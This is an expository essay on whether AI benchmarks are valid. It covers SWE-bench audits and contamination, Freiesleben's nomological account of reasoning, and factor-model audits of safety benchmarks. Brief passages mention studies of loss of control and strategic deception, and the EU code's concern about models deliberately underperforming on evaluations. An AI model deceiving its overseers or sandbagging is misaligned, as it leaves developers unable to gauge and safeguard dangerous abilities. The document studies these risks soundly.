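OpenAI found errors in the other direction. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

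In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem from the program pylint, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

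OpenAI chose the problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and tracks benchmarks, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

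OpenAI's audit and METR's study are compatible, although one of METR's results seems to conflict with the audit. METR also asked its maintainers to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and they found a valid change for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers, who asked whether a solution worked. If the tests rejected a change that worked but was badly written, OpenAI would count the rejection as wrong and METR would count it as correct. OpenAI's audit is much better evidence about how many tests are unfair.

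#### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had been exposed to the answers. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software.

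Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, so the 6.2 points aren't an estimate of how much contamination raised the scores.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them through its questions, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material, but it does not measure how many points they gained from it.

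#### The other criteria

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If two developers each report a score from their own scaffold, the difference between their models could easily be smaller than the scaffold's effect. An evaluator comparing models should therefore use one scaffold for all of them, while an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should try several.

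The problems in SWE-bench Verified are not very representative of programming work. They all come from 12 Python projects, and in METR's sample the human fix changed only about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier METR study with harder tasks, the average was over 500.

The size of the benchmark also limits what small differences mean. If we treat the 500 problems as a random sample, a score of 80% has a standard error of

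$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points on either side. The comparison between two models is somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same problems, but a lead of one point is still weak evidence that a model is better. More problems of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty. They wouldn't do anything about unfair tests or contamination.

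OpenAI's audit, about 18 months after the benchmark came out, was essentially the error analysis that Bean and colleagues recommend. It was one-sided because the engineers examined problems that a model tended to fail. Finding solutions that pass when they shouldn't requires reading solutions that passed, as METR's maintainers did.

#### The replacement had similar flaws

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. But when OpenAI audited this benchmark too, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%), while a review by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement found 200 (27.4%).

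By these counts, 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, but the best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. To pass tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, a model would need to guess well or remember some of the original code.

Both benchmarks use tasks collected automatically from the history of existing projects. As OpenAI points out, developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the issue doesn't record. Such tests aren't meant to accept every valid solution. Doing well on both benchmarks would be weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems, because the scores share a method and many of its errors.

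### Three other sets of criteria

Bean and colleagues wrote mainly for people who build benchmarks, whereas Epoch AI writes for people who read scores and want to know whether to trust them. In October 2026 it launched a series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch grades each benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or decides that there isn't enough information for a verdict. Two weeks after the launch, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed, and four lacked enough information.

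Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now lists the benchmark as Flawed, alongside the older estimate that 5% to 10% of its problems contain errors. A single grade can't reflect that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The same benchmark may be good enough to show that models improved greatly between 2024 and 2025, but useless for ranking the best models of 2026.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged how well 19 studies support particular claims. The studies examine properties that could lead to developers losing control of an AI system, such as strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated each study using a fixed list of questions and settled differences by majority vote. They gave a rating of "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each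 of three dimensions: content validity, construct validity in a narrower sense (whether the study measures the intended property at all), and external validity (whether the results generalise to real use).

Under Uuk and colleagues' rule, one "insufficient" rating makes the evidence speculative, however good the study is otherwise. If most ratings are "caution", the property is judged weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the finding. Bean and colleagues have no such rule, and a benchmark with one severe flaw could still satisfy most of their checklist. The stricter approach makes sense for safety decisions, because a large and careful test can still measure the wrong thing. It also makes the verdict sensitive to individual ratings. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Harsher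 scoring would have given "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have given "weakly plausible".

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a mistake in the method. Reproducibility means that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result. Neither Bean and colleagues nor Uuk and colleagues list reproducibility as a separate item.

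The code also puts far more weight on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Signatories have to use strong elicitation methods and guard against models that deliberately underperform. The code does this because a developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may release a model without the safeguards it needs, whereas a company that chooses a coding assistant on an exaggerated benchmark result loses some money. METR's study used single attempts with one scaffold, which is a reasonable guide to how useful the models were in that setup but would be a poor way to establish the most they could do.

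### Can any benchmark satisfy all of this?

Some criteria conflict. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can exploit the format, and real users rarely ask questions that way. Free-form answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to grade. Public tasks allow outsiders to find errors, as OpenAI and METR did with SWE-bench Verified, but they are also likely to end up in training data. Private tasks are less likely to end up there, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Because of these conflicts, rejecting every benchmark that fails a criterion would be unreasonable.

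Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on the checklist, because practical trade-offs are sometimes necessary. They recommend that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped, so that readers can decide whether the benchmark suits their needs.

An explanation is a good answer for real trade-offs. An evaluator with several tests can even benefit from these trade-offs, for example by using a public benchmark that anyone can inspect alongside a private one that models are unlikely to have seen. But explaining a flaw doesn't fix it. If a sixth of the tests reject correct solutions, the scores are wrong by some unknown amount, whether or not the makers disclose it. Bean and colleagues also don't rank the items, so readers have to work out which failures invalidate the claim they care about.

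GSM8K fails some of these requirements but can still support at least a narrow claim. Its makers conducted no error analysis and kept no tasks private. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some had seen the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more doubtful when people cite the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

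## Reasoning: a capability defined by its relations to others

Whether GSM8K scores are evidence of reasoning depends on what reasoning is, and we can observe reasoning only through what people or models do on particular tasks. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares three accounts of what ties a test to a concept like reasoning. Each account also implies a criterion for when several tests measure the same concept.

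### Three accounts of construct validity

The oldest account comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They held that scientists say what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the network these laws form "nomological", meaning lawlike. The laws connect concepts with each other and with things people can observe.

In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with how tense other students rate them, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern supports the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety and counts against the claim that it measures academic ambition.

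On the nomological account, two tests measure one concept if the network ties both of them to it. The tests can look completely different, and nobody has to compare them directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in ways that don't overlap, because treating them as one quantity makes theoretical sense. (Bridgman would have counted two concepts.)

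The psychologist Samuel Messick developed the inferential account, and Michael Kane later refined it. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes validity in Messick's account as a property of the inferences people draw from test scores, rather than of the test. On this account, two tests would count as tests of reasoning to the extent that the evidence supports the same conclusions about reasoning from both. A test of syllogisms might support the conclusion that a model can find contradictions in a contract, but not that it can plan a journey.

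In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler, causal account. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Several tests therefore all measure reasoning only if one real attribute affects the scores on each. This is common-cause measurement with the added requirement that the cause be real.

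#### The case for the network, and two replies

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models. The causal account assumes that reasoning exists inside a model, and it is unclear what this would mean beyond the model behaving in ways we associate with reasoning in people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the parts of a model that produce its behaviour, have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben doesn't think they have found anything as convincing for a broad capability. A defender of the causal account could refuse to speak of measuring a model's capability until someone finds its cause, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because capability words help people describe and predict what models do.

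He objects that the inferential account gives little help in working out what reasoning is. The account also counts the ethical consequences of using a test as part of the test's validity, which makes it hard to say where anyone establishes validity. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical concepts usually need a nomological network.

Borsboom and colleagues have a strong reply, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Suppose reasoning scores and working-memory scores correlate across models as the network implies they should. Differences in training computation could still explain the correlation, even if neither test measured what its name suggests. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the process by which an attribute affects the scores. This is more practical for AI than for people. As Sühr and colleagues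 point out, researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether its scores change as the theory predicts.

Freiesleben answers that a common cause would produce systematic correlations, so finding the expected ones is at least necessary for showing that such a cause exists. Even if there is no common cause, a good fit gives some justification for describing models in the terms of human psychology. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than most people would take "this model reasons well" to mean.

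A defender of the inferential account can reply that a network clarifies what a word means but doesn't settle the decisions people have to make with test scores. A company can't tell from the correlation between reasoning and working memory whether to let a model fill in tax forms. Cronbach and Meehl partly agreed, since they wrote that one validates "a principle for making inferences" rather than a test. Freiesleben accepts that the inferential tradition will become useful once researchers understand the capabilities better and turn to the legal and ethical implications of scores. But developers and governments already base decisions on benchmarks, so it is hard to see why this work should wait. Freiesleben also mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary, which seems sensible because they mostly address different questions.

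Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to have less trouble, because they can easily run more tests on the same model, whereas people get tired. But independent models are scarce. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one leaderboard derive from a very small number of originals.

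### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

Freiesleben takes his network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. Psychologists developed the model through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and inferring a smaller number of underlying abilities.

The model has three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The top level is a single general factor, $g$, which many people interpret as general intelligence. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed, visual processing, smell and touch. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities. Freiesleben's examples of narrow reasoning abilities are induction (such as continuing a sequence), deduction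 (such as solving a syllogism) and planning (such as a search that takes several steps).

People who do well on tests of one broad ability tend to do well on tests of the others. In CHC, $g$ explains this pattern, though psychologists still disagree about whether $g$ is a real thing or a convenient summary. The network requires only that the abilities correlate in the expected way, so Freiesleben doesn't need to settle this disagreement.

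In CHC, "reasoning" refers to an ability with several narrower parts and particular relations to working memory, speed and other abilities, rather than to any one task. On this view, a model that continues number sequences perfectly but fails at syllogisms and planning has shown only one part of reasoning.

### From a network to a reasoning benchmark

Freiesleben turns the nomological account into a procedure with four steps.

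Before writing any questions, the researcher draws the network by listing the tasks that make up reasoning, weighting each one, and stating how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. In Freiesleben's illustration, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. The second expectation has to come from outside CHC, because emotional intelligence isn't one of McGrew's 16 broad abilities. $g$ links all 16, so CHC alone offers no obvious pair that should be unrelated. Starting with the network makes it harder to leave out part of the concept just because no dataset for it is available.

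The researcher builds and validates a benchmark for each task. For sequence continuation, one question might be "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", with 21 scored as correct and any other answer as an error. To validate the benchmark, the researcher checks its content validity, makes sure that the models haven't seen the questions, and compares it with other benchmarks for the same task. Criterion validity also matters if a company plans to use the scores to choose a model for tax forms.

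This example question would probably fail the check for prior exposure, because it uses the famous Fibonacci sequence and a model could recall the answer. For the same reason, Freiesleben warns against giving models a standard human test, such as the Wechsler scales, and taking the score at face value.

**Combine the benchmarks and check the correlations.** The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores:

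$$R = \sum_i w_i T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the score on task $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The researcher calculates such scores for every model on a leaderboard, does the same for working memory and emotional intelligence, and compares the correlations with the network.

This is component measurement, so sequence and syllogism scores wouldn't have to correlate. But psychologists grouped the narrow abilities because people's scores on them correlated. A researcher who borrows the grouping should therefore check whether it also holds among models. Freiesleben's procedure doesn't explicitly require this check.

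Using an average is also an assumption. In a third paper titled *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe several alternatives from educational testing, including models in which each question requires particular skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. In one version, a test-taker needs every skill a question involves, and in another, any one of them is enough. If real problems require both induction and deduction, the first version fits them better than an average, which would let excellent induction make up for a lack of deduction.

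If the correlations don't match the network, the researcher has to revise the benchmarks, the network or both, and then check again.

### Why a failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong

Suppose that reasoning and emotional intelligence correlate at 0.7 across models, although the network predicts that they are unrelated. This is quite likely, since nearly all AI benchmarks correlate positively. The correlation would be compatible with several explanations. The questions about emotions may really be logic puzzles about people, or the reasoning benchmark may reward general skill with language. Both benchmarks may also be valid, and the two abilities may go together in language models because the same training improves both.

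Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A prediction $P$ never follows from a theory alone. It follows from the network $N$, the claim $T$ that the tests measure what they should, and further assumptions $A$, for example that nobody made a mistake in running the tests. In logical notation,

$$(N \land T \land A) \Rightarrow P, \quad \text{so} \quad \neg P \Rightarrow (\neg N \lor \neg T \lor \neg A).$$

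If the prediction fails, at least one of the three is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl listed the same possibilities for psychological tests: the test doesn't measure the concept, the network is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction.

They thought the choice should depend on how well other evidence supports each part. As an invented example, suppose a researcher is 95% sure of the network and 70% sure of the tests, that these are independent, and that the prediction succeeds only if both are right. The prediction then fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335. After a failure, the probability that the tests are wrong is 0.30/0.335, or about 90%, while for the network it is only about 15%. (These add up to more than 100% because both may be wrong.) If the researcher had been only 70% sure of the network as well, each would have about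 a 59% probability of being wrong after a failure.

Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate them properly. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified and its replacement support this. But the strong evidence for CHC comes from people, so for language models the situation is closer to 70% and 70% than to 95% and 70%. Always blaming the benchmarks is also risky, because a researcher who keeps rewriting questions until the correlations look human will end up with tests that confirm the human network whether or not it fits. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl required new data after any change to the test or the network. They also thought nobody should use the test for final decisions until the conflict was resolved.

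### Different networks, different concepts

If a concept gets its meaning from a network, changing the network changes the concept. Freiesleben accepts this and concludes that researchers who place reasoning in different networks have different conceptions of it, whether or not they notice.

In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for openly attacking others, while another also includes hostility that a person represses. If quiet people with repressed hostility score high on a test, the second psychologist could conclude that it measures aggressiveness, and the first that it doesn't. Similarly, two suites of reasoning tests may rank models differently because they rest on different concepts of reasoning.

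Taken strictly, this view would make almost every disagreement about reasoning conceptual. Two researchers who disagree about whether reasoning correlates with processing speed would have different networks of relations, and so would mean different things by "reasoning". Every discovery about reasoning would also change the concept. Bridgman's view faces a similar objection, that it multiplies concepts without end.

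Cronbach and Meehl reduced this problem by asking only that users accept "substantially the same" network. A working definition can be more precise by stating which abilities are parts of reasoning and leaving the correlations with other abilities as hypotheses. Researchers would then have different concepts only if they disagreed about the parts, and they could measure any correlation they disagreed about.

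### *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, bases a large AI evaluation on CHC. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The evaluation leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and derives ten domains from the rest of CHC. Each domain is worth 10 points, for a maximum of 100. The table gives the scores reported in October 2025, for models that are now far from the best.

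| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

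Reasoning has five parts. Induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2 points each, and planning and adaptation 1 point each. Adaptation means inferring an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. GPT-5 got full marks on deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks on induction and none on adaptation.

The evaluation specifies tasks and gives examples instead of using a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different scores, but they consider this approach more robust than a fixed benchmark because solving a particular dataset doesn't prove that a model can do the task.

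CHC contributes mainly to content validity here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that because the ten domains are fixed in advance, a system can't pass by excelling only at the few that suit it. It adds that the AI researchers still had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean. The choice of mean can greatly change the total. A geometric mean, for example, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory storage.

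The evaluation doesn't test the relations in the network. It scores only two models, and a correlation based on two points is always 1, −1 or undefined. Freiesleben cites the paper as a sign that some models reason very well but have very poor working memory, which would conflict with CHC. GPT-5's scores are weak evidence for this. A positive correlation allows individual exceptions, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on both abilities. GPT-5 also got full marks for working memory with text. It lost all its points on sounds, images and tasks that combine them, so the low score may mostly reflect how Hendrycks and colleagues divided up working memory.

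Their description of "capability contortions" is better evidence that abilities relate differently in models than in people. Developers make up for models' lack of long-term storage by giving them very long inputs, which count as working memory. People can't do this to nearly the same extent, so there was no reason to include such a substitution in CHC.

#### One human theory, several concepts

Even researchers who start from CHC can define reasoning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat theory of mind as part of reasoning, and also describe it as a social skill. Freiesleben expects reasoning scores to be uncorrelated with social intelligence. Skill at inferring people's beliefs would therefore raise a model's reasoning score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but under Freiesleben's, a reasoning benchmark that depended on this skill would be measuring the wrong thing. Excluding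 theory of mind lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 7 out of 10 to 5 out of 8, or from 70% to 62.5%, with no change in the model's behavior.

Researchers' working definitions of generality also differ in how much weight they give the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) use CHC to score how general an AI system is, but they keep only five domains. Four cognitive domains account for half of the score, and one sensory and motor domain accounts for the other half, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. A system with full marks in the four cognitive domains and none in the fifth would score 0.5 out of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct anything for a lack of motor skill, since they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

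### Should human psychology be the starting point?

Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests on AI at all. Psychologists choose a test's questions and fit its scoring to the answers of a particular human population. A language model doesn't belong to that population, and the concept behind the test may not apply to it either, just as a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

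To compare people with models, researchers would need what psychometricians call measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the test score, $\xi$ is the ability, $g$ is the group a test-taker belongs to (not the general factor), and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Under this condition, test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whether they are people or models. A model that has memorised the answers violates the condition because it scores higher than a person who reasons equally well.

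Sühr and colleagues show how to check part of this with a personality test. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness (how strongly the answers depend on the trait) was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

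This is good evidence against using that item to measure GPT-4's personality, but much weaker evidence about reasoning. Personality questionnaires ask test-takers to describe themselves, whereas reasoning tests have correct answers. The experiment also treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. A closer test would compare how scores on reasoning tasks correlate across many different models with how they correlate across people.

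Invariance can also fail between models. The benchmark MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer could raise a model's average considerably by training it on law. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say this would increase the model's general intelligence.

Freiesleben has two reasons for starting from human psychology anyway. First, CHC is a mature theory with a lot of evidence behind it, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for models. Second, when people hear that a model is good at reasoning, they expect what they would expect of a person who is good at reasoning, so a definition based on the human network keeps the technical meaning close to what they will understand.

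The two positions overlap. Freiesleben wants to borrow the human theory but agrees that human tests may not be valid for models. Sühr and colleagues say that any claim to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart has to make sense within the networks established for humans. They differ mainly over what to do if the human network fits models badly. Sühr and colleagues would look for new concepts that describe how models differ from one another, while Freiesleben would keep the word "reasoning" and allow its network to diverge from CHC. This is reasonable for small changes. But on his own account each revision also changes the concept, and after enough of them "reasoning" would no longer mean what users take it to mean. His second reason for starting from human psychology would then favour a new word.

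## Statistical audits of what benchmarks measure

Freiesleben's procedure starts with a theory of reasoning and checks it against scores. Other researchers start with scores from many models on many tests and look for the smallest number of abilities that would explain the pattern. If scores on several tests named after one concept have a common cause, one ability should be enough to explain how those tests rank the models.

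### One ability and many scores

The simplest model of this kind comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that predicts answers from a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. The model is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(a(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

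where $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $a$ is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A larger slope means that scores rise more sharply around that point. Only the difference between $C$ and $D$ matters, so an ability of 2 means nothing except in relation to the other models and tests.

The table gives expected scores for three models on two tests, with $a = 1$.

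| Ability | Test with D = 1 | Test with D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 50% | 12% |
| C = 2 | 73% | 27% |
| C = 3 | 88% | 50% |

The model with $C = 2$ scores 73% on one test and 27% on the other because the second test is harder. Both scores are consistent with the same ability, although they may seem to conflict if both tests have "reasoning" in their names.

The same improvement can also look large on one test and small on another. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which compares programs that control robots, uses a version of the model without a slope. On its scale, doubling a program's capability raises its expected score from 50% to 67% on one test, but only from 90% to 95% on an easier one.

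The formula also shows why a difference in difficulty can't reverse a ranking. If model A has more of the ability than model B, A's expected score is higher on every test with a positive slope. If A leads on one such test and B on another, chance or a second influence must have caused one of the leads.

If model A leads on one test and model B leads on another, the evidence against a single ability is only as strong as the weaker lead. Suppose each test has 500 questions and both models score around 70%. The standard error of the difference between their scores on each test is then about 2.9 percentage points, if their errors are independent. A six-point lead for A on one test and a one-point lead for B on the other could easily occur if both tests measure the same ability. A six-point lead for each model would be much harder to explain that way. A researcher who searches many pairs of models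 for the most striking reversal needs a stricter standard, because some pairs will reverse by chance.

Benchmarks that measure two separate abilities can still rank models in the same order if every model that has more of one ability also has more of the other. Finding no reversals is therefore only limited evidence for a single ability.

### When rankings hold and scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring how good any one model is. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it online and competed on it for years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt lists the usual criticisms, including that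 researchers overfit to the tests and that results don't transfer to the real world. He accepts them but still wants to explain why benchmarks led to real progress.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that model rankings replicate across datasets, although accuracy doesn't carry over even between similar ones. Popular image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings transfer well to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

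This is what the one-factor model predicts if datasets differ mainly in difficulty. However, the researchers retrained each design, so the ImageNot experiment supports a claim about designs rather than finished models. Rankings also can't answer every question. For example, a government that wants to know whether any model can take over a company's network learns little from knowing that model A is better at it than model B.

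Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models because nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on. A worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) studied this problem by comparing how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 24% of pairs in opposite orders on average.

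Agreement was hardly better between benchmarks for the same skill. It was 0.55 between the two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K. Chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two question-answering benchmarks still disagreed substantially after Zhang and colleagues had aligned the benchmarks' rankings as far as the confidence intervals allowed.

To give every model the same preparation, they then fine-tuned each one on a benchmark's training data before testing it on that benchmark. Average agreement rose to 0.76, which lowers the share of reversed model pairs to about 12%, and agreement between the mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This is strong evidence that unequal preparation, rather than separate abilities, caused many of the original reversals.

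But fine-tuning also changes what the tests measure. Scores after fine-tuning on the task show a model's potential, but someone who plans to use the model as it is needs to know its present performance. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring both, though some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

When reversals remain, adding weak models to a ranking that combines the tests can change which model leads. Hardt compares this problem to that of designing a fair election. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tests. A beats B on the first two and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests but finish between them on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither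 model has changed.

### Several abilities

If one ability can't explain the scores, researchers can add more. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the usual extension of the logistic model. With two abilities, it is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_1 C_1 + a_2 C_2 - b)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how strongly the question depends on each ability, and $b$ sets its overall difficulty. Let A have abilities (2, 0) and B have (0, 2), and let $b = 1$. On a question that depends only on the first ability, with $a_1 = 1$, A has a 73% chance of success and B has 27%. On a question that depends only on the second, the figures swap. On one that depends on both, with weights of 0.5, each model has a 50% chance. A reversal is no longer a puzzle, and the weights show which questions are responsible for it.

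In September 2026, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 used this approach in *BenchMIRT* to check what safety benchmarks measure. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six test general reasoning, and ten come from a suite of safety tests. Although the analysis wasn't given these categories, it produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

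Most benchmarks matched their intended dimension, but some safety tests didn't. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who is who. A low score may therefore reflect poor comprehension rather than prejudice.

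WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, for example about biological agents. Its scores were also more strongly related to reasoning than to safety, but negatively. Models that reason better got lower scores because the safety suite gives credit for refusing or failing to provide the knowledge, so a model can score well simply by lacking it.

Some benchmarks mix different kinds of question. In WildJailbreak, harmful requests were associated with safety, while harmless requests, which test whether a model refuses too much, were associated with reasoning. Most HarmBench questions depended on safety, but requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, depended on it much less. This mix makes an average over all of a benchmark's questions hard to interpret as a safety score, though Ai2 doesn't conclude that the benchmarks are flawed.

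Two years earlier, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised a similar concern in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variance. They then compared this score with results on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score and 0.80 with training compute. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements of this kind as progress on safety. Unlike Ai2's method, theirs gave each benchmark a single correlation with capability, so it couldn't separate the questions within a benchmark.

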